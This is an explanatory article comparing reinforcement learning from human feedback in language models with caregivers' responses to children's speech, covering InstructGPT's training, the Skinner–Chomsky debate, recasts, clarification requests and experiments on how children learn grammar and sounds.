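# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles caregiver feedback in language acquisition

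## The two kinds of feedback and the dispute over them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher on a measure learned from people's judgements. Caregiver feedback is how parents and other adults ordinarily respond to what a young child says. Some linguists and cognitive scientists now compare the two because both seem to give the learner a response to its own attempts, which exposure to language alone does not provide. There is dispute over how similar they are.

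In an example of caregiver feedback from Fourtassi's *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, a child says "Need some milk," the caregiver says "Hm?" and the child tries again with "I need some milk." Fourtassi labels the first attempt a subject omission and the second a correction. The caregiver didn't tell the child that the subject was missing. If the child took "Hm?" to be about grammar, the child found the error alone.

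The other kind of feedback comes from a rater, a person who judges a model's outputs for training. A rater might read two answers to the request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", mark one as better and go on to the next pair. The request is a sample prompt from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The rater's judgement doesn't change the model immediately. It goes into a dataset used to train a second model, whose numerical scores are later used to train the first.

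### How RLHF works

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, including articles, books and websites. At each point in the text, it assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have been a little more probable. After enough of this, the model writes fluent text. But continuing a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks, which is why Ouyang and colleagues train the model further. Engineers call this fine-tuning. The model keeps its general abilities, and a much smaller set of data changes how it uses them.

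RLHF is fine-tuning by reward. In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high numbers. In a video game the number can be the score, but nobody can write down a scoring rule for "a good answer", so engineers estimate one from people's choices. According to *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this works for games and robotics, with people judging less than 1 per cent of the learner's interactions with its environment.

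For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and went through three steps.

1. Demonstrations. The contractors wrote good answers themselves, and the model trained to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. Preferences. The model produced several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranked them. From the rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, the engineers trained a reward model, which gives any answer a single number predicting how the contractors would judge it.
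3. Optimisation. The language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation changed the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers became more probable. These prompts carried no human labels at all.

Writing a demonstration is more like speaking in front of a child than responding to one, so the comparison with caregivers depends on the preferences and the optimisation. The procedure worked well in the judgment of the raters, who preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

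### What researchers call the caregiver's replies

A clarification request, such as "hm?", "what?" or "huh?", is a reply showing that the listener did not understand. A recast, which some authors call a reformulation, keeps the child's meaning but corrects the form. For example, the child says "he goed" and the adult answers "yes, he went". A recast gives the child the correct form, whereas after a clarification request the child has to work out the correction.

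A contingent response is any reply that depends, in time and content, on what the learner has just said or done. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) describes an experiment by Goldstein, King and West that isolates the timing. They had mothers smile at their eight-month-old infants and move closer, without speaking. One group did this when their infants vocalised, and the other did it at times unrelated to the infants' sounds. The infants who got contingent responses vocalised more and made higher-quality sounds. With an older child, content matters too. In an example from *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026), a child says "I eat" and the caregiver answers "Mommy eats too", keeping the child's topic and sentence frame.

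Negative evidence is information that a form is not part of the language. An adult saying "we don't say 'goed'" would be the clearest example, but caregivers rarely do that. Ordinary talk provides positive evidence. A child who hears "he went" learns that "went" is possible, but not whether "goed" is possible too, since English sometimes allows two forms, such as "dreamed" and "dreamt". A recast or a "hm?" could provide negative evidence if the child treats it as a comment on form. But the caregiver may instead be responding to a mispronounced word or a wrong one. Working out which part of an utterance prompted the response is called the credit assignment problem. It also arises in RLHF, where one number rates a whole answer.

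### The dispute

Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, argue that children and large language models learn language in deeply different ways. They say children learn from meaningful, intentional exchanges situated in a shared environment. A child hears "bear gone" as a favourite stuffed animal disappears and guesses that the phrase describes the disappearance. Later the child hears "ball gone" as a ball disappears, compares the two occasions, and infers the pattern "X gone", with an open slot. Each guess is uncertain, but patterns that help the child communicate grow stronger, while those that hinder communication fade or take on another function. Large language models instead learn from text, deriving a word's meaning from the words around it. Beuls and Van Eecke attribute several of the models' weaknesses to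 this, including their need for large amounts of data and their difficulty with pragmatic reasoning.

The reply is that this picture describes only pretraining. In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) accept that GPT-2 and the earliest versions of GPT-3 learned passively, like sponges. Most later models also went through RLHF, in which people approve or disapprove of the model's own output. They call this an idealised form of language feedback, but say outright that it is not fully comparable with the rich social feedback that children get.

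A critic can answer that RLHF is interaction in name only, and the InstructGPT procedure partly supports this view. The rater never replies to the model, and no person is present during optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues also report that most of the rankings were of answers from models trained only on demonstrations, so the reward model had learned largely from reactions to an earlier model's answers. In contrast, the child in the milk example heard "hm?" immediately, in response to that utterance, from the person who could fetch the milk.

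Still, the sponge picture is out of date as a description of a finished chatbot, because the model's outputs during optimisation affect its later outputs. Nothing like that happens in pretraining. Whether to call this "interaction" depends partly on what one wants the word for.

### Four questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "resembles", which covers four separate questions. Someone can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

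The model's learning rule is known exactly because engineers wrote it to make rewarded outputs more probable, but the child's is a conjecture. Liu and colleagues describe the idea that children learn in a "reinforcement-like" way, taking replies as positive or negative and keeping or adjusting their utterances accordingly. They test caregivers' replies by turning them into rewards for small language models. Such an experiment can show that the replies contain something useful to a reinforcement learner, but not that children learn this way, because the experimenters chose the models' learning rule.

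The two kinds of feedback also differ in the information a learner could get from them. A recast includes the right words, whereas a preference only shows which of two answers someone chose, and the reward model then turns it into a number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning algorithms needed feedback in numerical form to operate. According to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the standard methods, including RLHF, still reduce all feedback to single numbers or two-way preferences. Newer methods, surveyed in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), train on comments in plain language, so conclusions about RLHF may not apply to the methods that replace it.

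The two kinds of feedback could share a rule and carry similar information but still change quite different things. The child in the example was still leaving out subjects, whereas a model that enters RLHF already writes fluent sentences, and raters mostly judge whether its answers are helpful and true.

Finally, the two kinds of feedback differ in the social relation behind them. A caregiver wants to know what the child wants, while a rater is paid to judge answers, usually to requests that someone else wrote. One can think this difference is decisive for learning, or that it doesn't matter as long as the signal is good.

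Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues argue mainly from the effect of the feedback, citing evidence that models with RLHF use language in a more human-like way. Beuls and Van Eecke argue from the relation between the learner and the person giving feedback, and from the information that their shared situation provides. To that extent, neither side addresses the other's argument.

### Skinner, Chomsky and the word "reinforcement"

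In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) treated speech as behaviour shaped by its consequences. If a child says "Candy!" and someone hands over candy, the candy reinforces the response, making it more probable on later occasions. The child becomes more likely to say the word around people who have supplied candy before, and more likely still if one of them is visibly holding some. Crying begins as an inborn reaction and becomes verbal, in Skinner's sense, once parental attention regularly follows it. His basic datum was the probability that a speaker will produce a given response at a given time, which he called the response's strength.

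Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, granted that terms such as "reinforcement" have a clear meaning in the laboratory. When a rat presses a bar and receives a food pellet, it presses more, and an observer can identify the pellet without first checking its effect on the rat. Chomsky complained that in *Verbal Behavior* almost anything could count as a reinforcer. Skinner wrote of a child reinforced automatically by imitating the sound of an airplane, and of a writer reinforced by readers centuries away. In this usage, "X is reinforced by Y" amounts to "X likes Y" or "X wants Y", and explains nothing. Worse, if a reinforcer is by definition whatever strengthens behaviour, then the law that reinforcement strengthens behaviour cannot be false. When discussing how one word comes to prompt another, Skinner wrote that an account of a specific case must name an actual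 reinforcing event instead of a vague "advantage", but he added in the next sentence that this was not necessary in general.

Chomsky supported his case with evidence as well as logic. Rats that had wandered through a maze without reward made far fewer errors once food appeared than rats new to the maze, so they had already learned the layout. Children of immigrants pick up a second language from other children in the street, without an adult carefully shaping their speech. Textbooks often say that Chomsky won the debate. Sturdy and Nicoladis think that psychologists gave up on reinforcement too quickly and should rule it out before proposing new mechanisms. They accept that reinforcement may not be enough to explain some things, such as how English-speaking children learn to form questions.

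RLHF brings the argument back in an odd form, because on the model's side Chomsky's demand is met. The reward is a number that exists before the weights change, so anyone can identify it apart from its effect. Response strength, which Chomsky thought hopelessly obscure in Skinner's hands, is a probability that the model computes. The unit of behaviour is the whole answer, by decree, just as the bar press was. Skinner's vocabulary, largely metaphor when he applied it to people talking, is close to literally true of the optimisation step. (Hunger is missing. Candy reinforces a child who lacks candy, and nothing in RLHF corresponds to the lack.)

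None of this supports Skinner's stronger claim that language learning requires reinforcement. GPT-3 wrote fluent English before human raters had judged any of its output, much like the rats that had learned the maze before they were rewarded. Counting pretraining as reinforcement because it strengthens correct predictions would stretch the term to cover any training signal, and Chomsky objected to that kind of stretching.

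A milder form of his objection applies to the raters. The statement "The model writes this way because raters preferred it" is true, but it explains little unless we know which features of the answers they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

The objection applies to the child's side of the comparison. Anyone who says that caregivers' feedback works like RLHF has to explain which part of a caregiver's reply corresponds to the numerical reward. It might be the milk, the smile, or the absence of "hm?". Liu and colleagues have to stipulate an answer before they can train anything. They count "okay" and staying on the child's topic in the child's favour, and "huh?" against. This is awkward for recasts. If a child says "he goed" and the caregiver replies "Yes,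 he went", the reply stays on topic and agrees with the child, so by that measure it rewards "he goed". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a learner rewarded for drawing replies that keep to its meaning may be rewarded for its mistakes.

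## What caregivers' responses tell a child about an utterance

A child who makes a grammatical mistake would benefit from knowing that there is a mistake, where it is, and what to say instead. Some responses, such as "No, say 'went'", provide all of this, while others, such as "hm?", only hint that something went wrong. Responses also differ in how reliably they follow mistakes. Caregivers rarely give complete corrections, and they often say "hm?" after grammatical sentences as well as ungrammatical ones.

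Linguists have argued for decades over caregivers' responses because the answer affects how much grammar must be innate. Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, give the example of a child who sometimes says "a cat" and sometimes just "cat" where English requires the article. The child can hear adults say "a cat" without learning that the bare noun is wrong, so either something in the child's mind rules it out or somebody's response does. Theorists who favour innate constraints usually start from the premise that no response does. Morgan and colleagues consider the evidence for that premise rather slim: some anecdotes, one study of explicit approval, and the fact that nobody had clearly shown what negative evidence would look like in talk with children.

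### Approval and correction

Brown and Hanlon (1970) examined transcripts of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, to see whether parents' explicit approval and disapproval depended on the grammar of what the child had said. They found that these depended instead on whether the statement was true. In an example that Morgan and colleagues give, a child says "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" and the adult answers "That's right." The sentence lacks an article and a verb and has the wrong pronoun, but Mama is a girl. A child who points at a cow and says "That's a horse" will probably hear "no", though the grammar is correct.

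Skinner conjectured that adults at first reinforce anything that vaguely resembles proper speech and later insist on closer approximations. Brown and Hanlon's finding counts against this if the reinforcer is "that's right", but parents may reinforce proper speech in other ways. For example, a parent who says "right" to everything true may still be slower to fetch the milk when the request is garbled.

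"Right" and "wrong" have the advantage of being easy for a child to recognise, because they are the same few words every time. Warm replies such as "that's amazing!", which Liu and colleagues treat as a separate kind of feedback, are also hard to miss, but the parent may be amazed by a tower of bricks rather than by the child's sentence about it.

Caregivers seldom correct children explicitly. In a famous exception, which McNeill reported in 1966, a caregiver corrected a child's double negative eight times without responding to what the child was trying to say. Explicit corrections are about grammar and contain the right form, but a child who learns that "goed" should be "went" still doesn't know whether "growed" or "showed" is also wrong.

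### Recasts

Recasts are much more common than explicit corrections and give the child nearly as much information. If a child says "See ball" and the adult says "See the ball", the child hears the right form and can find the mistake by comparing the two sentences. In a thesis on parents' reformulations, Hiller writes that they mark an error and correct it at the same time, and that they follow many kinds of error.

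But the adult hasn't said that anything was wrong, so the child has to infer it. Chouinard and Clark (2003) proposed that the child does this by comparing the two sentences, which have the same meaning but different forms. If the child assumes that adults express a meaning in the conventional way, the difference shows that the child's version was unconventional. In their study of five children, three learning English and two learning French, adults reformulated utterances with errors more often than they repeated correct ones.

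Morgan and colleagues doubt that the inference is so easy. "Right" sounds the same whatever came before it, but "See the ball" is a recast only if the child has just said something like "See ball". The child therefore has to remember its own sentence, compare it with the adult's and decide which differences matter. Adults also change children's sentences to describe a scene more fully or to shift the emphasis. To tell those changes from grammatical corrections, the child would need the grammar it is trying to learn.

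Morgan and colleagues also point out that adults recast grammatical sentences. Suppose a child says "He turned the light on" and the parent replies "Yes, he turned on the light." A child who took every recast as a correction would drop the first word order, but would soon take it up again after hearing other people use it. Hearing others use it is also evidence that recasts aren't corrections, as is hearing parents rephrase their own sentences. According to Morgan and colleagues, a child who kept treating recasts as corrections despite this evidence would need a strong built-in bias, which appeals to feedback were supposed to make unnecessary.

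That argument is strongest if a child treats each recast as conclusive evidence of an error. A child who treats recasts as weak evidence could allow for some being mere rephrasings, provided that recasts follow sentences with errors more often than correct ones.

Real recasts can also be incomplete. In one of Morgan and colleagues' examples, a child says "Sun fall down" and the adult replies, "The sun fall down? Well, yes, it looks like it." The adult adds the missing article but keeps the error "fall". A child who compares the two sentences finds one error, but the adult seems to have approved the other.

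### Clarification requests and prompts

When a caregiver asks for clarification, the child usually can't tell from the request where the problem is or how to fix it, and the caregiver may have asked only because the room was noisy.

Two more exchanges from Morgan and colleagues show that an adult's request can have little to do with grammar. One child asks "It's a motorboat duck?" and the adult says "What? Say it again." The child has used the article correctly, and the adult is presumably puzzled by the mention of a duck. Another child says "I eating a pear" and the adult asks "Are you saying pear?" This child's sentence is missing "am", but the adult is asking about the noun, so the child would be right only by luck if it concluded from the question that the sentence was ungrammatical.

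Some requests for clarification are more specific. An adult who asks "You saw what?" repeats the part of the sentence they understood and asks for the rest. This helps the child locate the problem, but only when the adult has missed part of the meaning. An adult who understands a sentence despite a missing "the" has no reason to ask.

A request for clarification may also prompt the child to try again. Saxton, Houston-Price and Dawson (2005), in *The prompt hypothesis*, consider whether clarification questions lead children to replace an error with the correct form. The child must already know something of the correct form to do this, since "what?" doesn't contain it. A prompt is therefore more useful to a child who sometimes says "goed" and sometimes "went" than to one who has never noticed "went". Whether children do correct themselves in this way is a separate question from what the request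 reveals about the utterance.

### Acknowledgements and replies that carry on

In *Communicative Feedback in language acquisition*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2023) use the term "communicative feedback" for the feedback that results when children and caregivers try to coordinate their understanding of each other. The concept is useful for thinking about responses like "hm?" and "okay" because it doesn't assume that caregivers are teaching, only that they want to know what the child means. Grammar affects this feedback indirectly, since a badly formed sentence is on average harder to understand.

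An acknowledgement shows that the caregiver understood, or at least was content to go on. It can be "okay" or "yeah", or a partial repetition, as when someone answers "It isn't very nice, is it?" with "It isn't." Acknowledgements are weak evidence of good grammar because people understand a great deal of bad grammar. Fourtassi reports that at least 40 per cent of children's errors are omissions of an element that the grammar requires. Listeners can easily fill in these omissions, as when a child says "need some milk" without the "I". So a child who leaves out subjects and articles can expect to hear "okay" quite often.

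Caregivers also reuse the child's sentence frame with different words. Since adults mostly speak grammatically, they are more likely to reuse a grammatical frame, even if they don't intend it as feedback. Liu and colleagues measure this reuse by tagging each word with its part of speech, listing the adjacent pairs of tags in each utterance, and dividing the number of shared pairs by the number in the longer list. If a child says "the dog sleeps" and the adult says "the cat sleeps", both utterances contain article–noun and noun–verb, so the score is 1. The score is lower when the adult supplies a missing word. If the child says "dog sleeps" and the adult says "the dog sleeps", the utterances share one pair out of two, so the score is 0.5.

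Counting shared pairs is a rather literal measure of frame reuse. Liu and colleagues illustrate reuse with "I eat" and "Mommy eats too", but "I" is a pronoun and "Mommy" a noun, so by a strict count the two share no pairs. More importantly for the child, the absence of reuse is little evidence of an error. "Where's the ball?" is a perfectly good question, but its natural answer, "Under the table", has a different frame.

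The most implicit response is a relevant reply. A child says "I want piece of it" and the adult answers "Here it is. Here's your piece." The child learns that the request worked. It worked despite the missing article, and nothing in the reply points out the omission, although the adult does use "piece" with a word before it. A reply that misses the child's point suggests that something went wrong, but it is as ambiguous as "hm?", and the adult may also not have been listening.

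Children learn more from relevance when they are learning how to converse. *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, by Bala, Heim and colleagues, studies how children learn to handle questions and answers. It distinguishes caregivers who reformulate or affirm what the child said from caregivers who demonstrate, by giving examples or modelling how an adult would do it. An answer can be a well-formed phrase but the wrong kind of answer, such as "a dog" in reply to "where?", and in that case a caregiver who responds to the meaning is responding to the error.

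### How often each response follows an error

Caregivers' responses can help with grammar only if they differ between grammatical and ungrammatical utterances. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984) reopened the question that Brown and Hanlon had seemed to settle, by looking at repetitions as well as approval. Four other studies followed in the same decade. Morgan and colleagues, two of whom had conducted one of these studies, summarise the results as showing that, in the early stages of language learning, adults are more likely to expand or recast an ungrammatical utterance than a grammatical one. After a grammatical utterance, they are more likely to repeat the child's exact words or move on with the conversation.

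Some of this difference is almost automatic. An adult who speaks grammatically will rarely repeat "See ball" word for word, so exact repetitions mostly follow grammatical sentences, whatever the adult intends. In one exception, a child says "I don't got nose bleed" and the adult repeats it exactly. Morgan and colleagues cite Valian's observation that the five studies differed in how broadly they defined their categories of adult responses and child utterances, so nobody can say exactly how far the studies agree.

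These studies depended on people judging children's utterances by hand. *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) automated the judgement. Three annotators first marked whether each utterance was grammatical in its context, using 20 transcripts from CHILDES, a public archive of conversations between children and adults. The children were between two and five. Context matters because "in the kitchen" is fine as an answer to "where's Daddy?" but odd as an opening remark. The researchers then trained a language model on these labels until it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, and ran it on 276,200 utterances from 321 children.

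Automatic labelling lets researchers look for differences too small to show up in a few families. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2023), in *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, found that when a child's utterance is ungrammatical, caregivers are less likely to acknowledge it and more likely to ask for clarification.

A difference like this can be real but small. Suppose caregivers ask for clarification after 18.3 per cent of ungrammatical utterances and 13.6 per cent of grammatical ones. More than four out of five ungrammatical utterances would then get no such request. If a third of a child's utterances were ungrammatical, only about 40 per cent of the requests would follow an error, because the child would say twice as many things correctly as incorrectly.

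The true difference could also be larger or smaller than the one researchers measure with automatic labels. If the labelling program makes random mistakes, it mixes grammatical and ungrammatical utterances, and the measured difference is too small. Mistakes that aren't random may make it too large. For example, the program could easily label a mumbled fragment "ungrammatical" when the caregiver said "what?" mainly because of the mumbling.

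### How much evidence a request provides

A rough calculation from the same two assumed rates, 18.3 and 13.6 per cent, illustrates how much a child could learn from requests alone. The result does not come from any study.

A child might say a sentence, thinking it equally likely to be grammatical or ungrammatical, and hear "hm?" At the assumed rates, this response is 18.3/13.6, or about 1.35, times as likely after an ungrammatical utterance as after a grammatical one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the sentence is ungrammatical rise from 1 to 1 to about 1.35 to 1, which raises the probability from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent.

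The absence of a clarification request is also evidence. Caregivers would make no request after 81.7 per cent of ungrammatical utterances and 86.4 per cent of grammatical ones, so the odds of an error are multiplied by about 0.95, and the probability of an error falls from 50 per cent to just under 49. The child's belief that the utterance contained an error therefore rises quite a bit after the rare request and falls slightly when there is none.

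To find the average effect, it helps to use the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The unit is called a nat. If the sentence really is ungrammatical, the average evidence for this from one use is

$$0.183 \ln\frac{0.183}{0.136} + 0.817 \ln\frac{0.817}{0.864} \approx 0.0086 \text{ nats.}$$

Suppose the child gives up a sentence only when the odds are 99 to 1 that it is ungrammatical. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing that by 0.0086 gives roughly 530 uses. Over that many uses, an ungrammatical sentence would draw about 97 requests and a grammatical one about 72. The infallible informant that Gold imagined in his 1967 work on language learning would tell the child after one use whether the sentence was grammatical.

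Even 530 uses would not be enough for every child, since that is only the number the average child needs. The number of requests a child hears varies by chance, and about 7 per cent of children who had said an ungrammatical sentence 530 times would have heard so few that they still thought it more likely to be grammatical than not.

The calculation assumes that the child says the same sentence each time, that the responses are independent, that the child knows the two rates beforehand, and that the average rates apply to this sentence. Independence is the least plausible assumption. A caregiver who has worked out what "need some milk" means will understand it the next day too, and so would stop asking for clarification long before the five-hundredth use. The lack of requests would then wrongly suggest to the child that the sentence was correct.

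The number of uses needed depends heavily on how much more often caregivers ask for clarification after ungrammatical utterances than after grammatical ones. If they asked after 23 per cent of ungrammatical utterances, which would double the difference, about 140 uses would be enough. A child who also took account of acknowledgements, recasts and reused frames would have more information, but less than the sum of what each response provides separately, because the responses overlap. For example, an adult who recasts a sentence has usually understood it and so doesn't need to ask for clarification.

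### Marcus's objection

By the early 1990s, several researchers had argued that parents provide "noisy feedback", meaning responses whose frequency depends on whether the child's utterance was grammatical. In *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993), Marcus complained that nobody had explained how a child could use it. He estimated that a child would have to repeat a sentence verbatim at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical, which children don't do.

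The figure of 530 is higher still, but it depends on the assumed rates. If "reasonable certainty" means odds of 99 to 1, a child who needed 85 repetitions would get about 0.054 nats of information from each, six times as much as those rates provide. Marcus's objection therefore doesn't depend on feedback being as weak as the assumed rates imply.

Marcus also argued that no type of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages. Since nearly all children learn the grammar of their language anyway, he concluded that noisy feedback is unlikely to be necessary and that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their errors. Bala and colleagues' finding that the frequency and complexity of feedback change as children develop fits his first claim. His conclusion is less secure, because every child might need some type of feedback even if no single type is necessary for all of them.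 One child might rely on recasts, for example, and another on requests. And even if children could do without feedback, they might learn faster with it.

A more direct objection to the figure of 85 is that a child doesn't have to judge sentences one at a time. "See ball", "want cookie" and "dog sleeping" all lack an article. If the child adds up the responses to everything it says without an article, it may still need hundreds of such utterances, but no sentence has to occur twice. Independence is also much less of a concern, because each new sentence is one the caregiver hasn't already deciphered.

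Children make plenty of errors of a single type. Morgan and colleagues searched the transcripts of Adam, Eve and Sarah for singular nouns that needed an article or a similar word, and found 2,077 without one from Adam, 1,215 from Eve and 1,167 from Sarah. Eve's came from only 20 transcripts, recorded when she was 18 to 28 months old. At that rate she would have made 530 of these errors in about nine transcripts, and the transcripts contain only a small part of what she said in those months. All three children also used articles correctly slightly more often than they left them out. So each could in principle have compared the responses to "cat" with the responses to "a cat", without knowing in advance how often caregivers say "hm?"

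The comparison would cancel out some of the noise. A passing truck is as likely to drown out "a cat" as "cat", so over hundreds of utterances, traffic would prompt about as many requests for clarification after one as after the other. Noise that correlates with the error is harder to remove. "Lady hat on" lacks two articles and a verb. If children tend to leave out articles and verbs in the same sentences, missing verbs will also raise the number of requests that follow missing articles.

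Pooling also requires the child to sort its utterances in a useful way. "Need some milk" could go with other sentences that lack a subject, but also with sentences about milk, sentences beginning with "need", or sentences said with a full mouth. Each group would have its own rate of "hm?", so the child still has a credit assignment problem, because it must work out which group's shared feature is causing the trouble. Someone who believes in innate constraints can say that a child must be born with the right groups. Alternatively, the child learns them from listening, since by the time it starts leaving out articles it has heard thousands of nouns with articles in front of them. In that case feedback teaches the child less than it first appeared to, because the child already knows a lot about articles before anyone says "hm?"

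*Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* gives qualified support to pooling responses. In this computer experiment, Nikolaus and Fourtassi trained language models with rewards based on caregivers' clarification requests, and the models then produced more grammatical utterances. But the reward model had learned from the responses of many families, whereas a child hears only from its own.

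## Whether children learn language from feedback

Whether feedback is available to children, whether it helps them, and whether they need it to learn a language are separate questions. Caregivers recast errors and ask for clarification somewhat more often when a child's sentence is ungrammatical, so weak feedback is available. But children might never use the information about grammar in these responses, so experiments are needed to find out whether it helps.

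The claim that children need feedback to learn language matters most for the comparison with language models. If it is true, a model trained only on text lacks something essential, and whether RLHF can supply it becomes important. If feedback only helps children learn faster, a model trained without it might make up the difference with more text.

### Babbling

Some of the clearest experimental evidence is about sounds rather than grammar. *Social interaction shapes babbling* (Goldstein, King and West, 2003) reports an experiment on whether social responses shape infants' sounds as they shape birdsong. As described earlier, eight-month-olds babbled more and better when their mothers smiled in response to their sounds. The mothers timed their smiles this way only in the second of three ten-minute sessions, but the improvement continued after it. The infants of the 15 mothers who smiled at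 unrelated times babbled in the same way throughout, according to the American broadcaster KSL.

The mothers' smiles contained no speech for the infants to imitate, so in this respect the experiment resembles training with only a reward. But the mothers smiled at vocalising in general, not just at the better sounds. Reinforcement in Skinner's sense would therefore explain the increase in babbling more easily than the improvement in its quality.

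Goldstein and Schwade replaced the smiles with speech in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008). Mothers of infants aged nine and a half months said either a full vowel or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* reports that infants whose mothers spoke in response to their babbling produced more vowels if they heard vowels, and more consonant–vowel syllables if they heard words. Infants who heard their mothers' speech at times unrelated to their babbling did not take up its pattern. Both groups heard examples, so the timing must have made the infants more likely to use them.

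The effect is harder to measure in ordinary conversation. In *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022) analysed 367,774 sequences from 326 children aged 10 months to four years. In each sequence, a child vocalised, a caregiver did or did not respond, and the child vocalised again. After a speech-like sound, the child's next sound was about one percentage point more likely to be speech-like if the caregiver had responded within a second. Warlaumont and colleagues had earlier found a difference of 3.6 points. After an intelligible utterance, the next utterance was also more likely to be intelligible if the caregiver had responded, even allowing for the child's age.

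The response may not have caused these differences. A child who is facing its mother and speaking clearly is more likely to get a response, and is also more likely to speak clearly again a few seconds later. Goldstein and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding when the mothers would respond.

Training caregivers also partly avoids it. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes a programme in which McGillion and colleagues taught caregivers of 12-month-olds to notice what the infant was interested in and talk about it. In families of lower socioeconomic status, children's vocabulary grew faster each month if the caregivers had been trained. But these caregivers were giving their children words rather than judging the words the children used, so contingent talk can help children without telling them that anything was wrong.

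### Hearing the right form after the wrong one

Saxton's contrast theory explains how a child could learn from a recast without understanding that the adult meant to correct anything. If the child says "mouses" and the adult immediately says "mice", the child hears two forms with the same meaning, and the contrast gives the child a reason to reject "mouses". Hearing "mice" in some other conversation would provide only positive evidence, because the child wouldn't hear it in contrast to "mouses".

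To test this, Saxton (1997) taught 36 children, with an average age of five, the past tenses of six verbs, invented so that the children couldn't have learned them elsewhere. One was "pell", whose past tense was "pold". For some verbs, the child tried to produce the past tense and then heard the correct form. For others, the child heard the correct form first. The children used the correct form more often, and persisted less in their errors, when they had heard it after a mistake than when they had heard it first. Saxton and colleagues (1998) found the same advantage in a five-week study.

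In *Of Mouses and Mans*, Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024) put the difference at 5.2 standard deviations, so large that they calculated six children would be enough to detect it. They doubted that recasts work as well in everyday life, where children are usually not focused on learning verbs.

Saxton, Backley and Gallaway (2005) recorded 12 two-year-olds in everyday conversation for two hours and again 12 weeks later, and examined 13 categories of grammatical error. Corrective responses in the first recordings were associated with later improvements in the children's grammar, as contrast theory predicts, and 12 weeks is long enough to rule out mere echoing. But the sample was small, and with 13 categories some associations could appear by chance. Parents who recast a lot may also talk to their children more, which could explain the improvements.

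Other studies of conversation have found less evidence that recasts help children correct their errors. Morgan and colleagues found that children were no more likely to correct themselves after a recast than after a response that contained no correction. Waller and colleagues searched for irregular plurals in CHILDES and found 50 recasts of errors such as "mouses". Children tried the word again in only seven of their replies, and repeated the error in five of those.

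Immediate repetition is a poor measure of learning, so two corrections in 50 is weaker evidence against learning from feedback than it seems. If a child says "Look, mouses!" and the parent says "Yes, those are mice!", the child has no conversational reason to say the word again. The 43 replies without the word therefore don't show what the children noticed. The five repeated errors are stronger evidence, but five is a small number of cases.

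Waller and colleagues also ran two experiments in which three- and four-year-olds helped an adult repair a "dream machine" over a video call. The children named pictures before and after the game so that the researchers could measure how often they made errors such as "snowmans". During the game, some children heard the correct plural before their turn and then used it, while others spoke first and then heard the adult say the correct plural. Every child heard the correct form equally often, because the adult repeated it even when the child had been right.

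In the first experiment, with 56 children, the important information was how many of each thing the dream contained, as in "one snake and two snowmen". Errors fell from 68 to 48 per cent among children who heard the plural first, and from 69 to 64 per cent among those who heard it afterwards, a change small enough to be chance. In the second experiment, with 99 children, the child only had to say which things had moved into the dream, so the nouns themselves mattered. Each child learned some plurals each way. Errors fell from 81 to 55 per cent for plurals heard first, and from 85 to 61 per cent for those heard afterwards.

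The second experiment suggests that recasts can help when the child is attending to the word, but it doesn't show that they help as corrections. If children learned from the clash between "mouses" and "mice", they should have learned more from hearing "mice" after an error than before one, as they did in Saxton's experiments. They learned about the same amount either way, so a recast may just be another example of the right form.

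The findings may conflict because the children in Saxton's study had never said "pelled" before, whereas many in Waller's had probably been saying "mouses" for months. Waller and colleagues suggest that saying an error strengthens the habit, so a child who says "mouses" and then hears "mice" has practised only the wrong word. Saxton's children were also older and knew they were learning words. Waller and colleagues tested children only at the end of a 15-minute game, and they acknowledge that recasts might do better over weeks, as corrections did in Saxton's longer study.

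If the habit explanation is right, recasts work least well on the errors children make most often, even though caregivers have the most chances to give feedback on those errors.

### Trying again after "what?"

A clarification request doesn't give the child the right form to contrast with the error. Saxton, Houston-Price and Dawson tested their prompt hypothesis by asking two- and four-year-olds clarification questions at regular intervals in conversation. They compared how often the children corrected an error with how often they replaced a correct form with an error.

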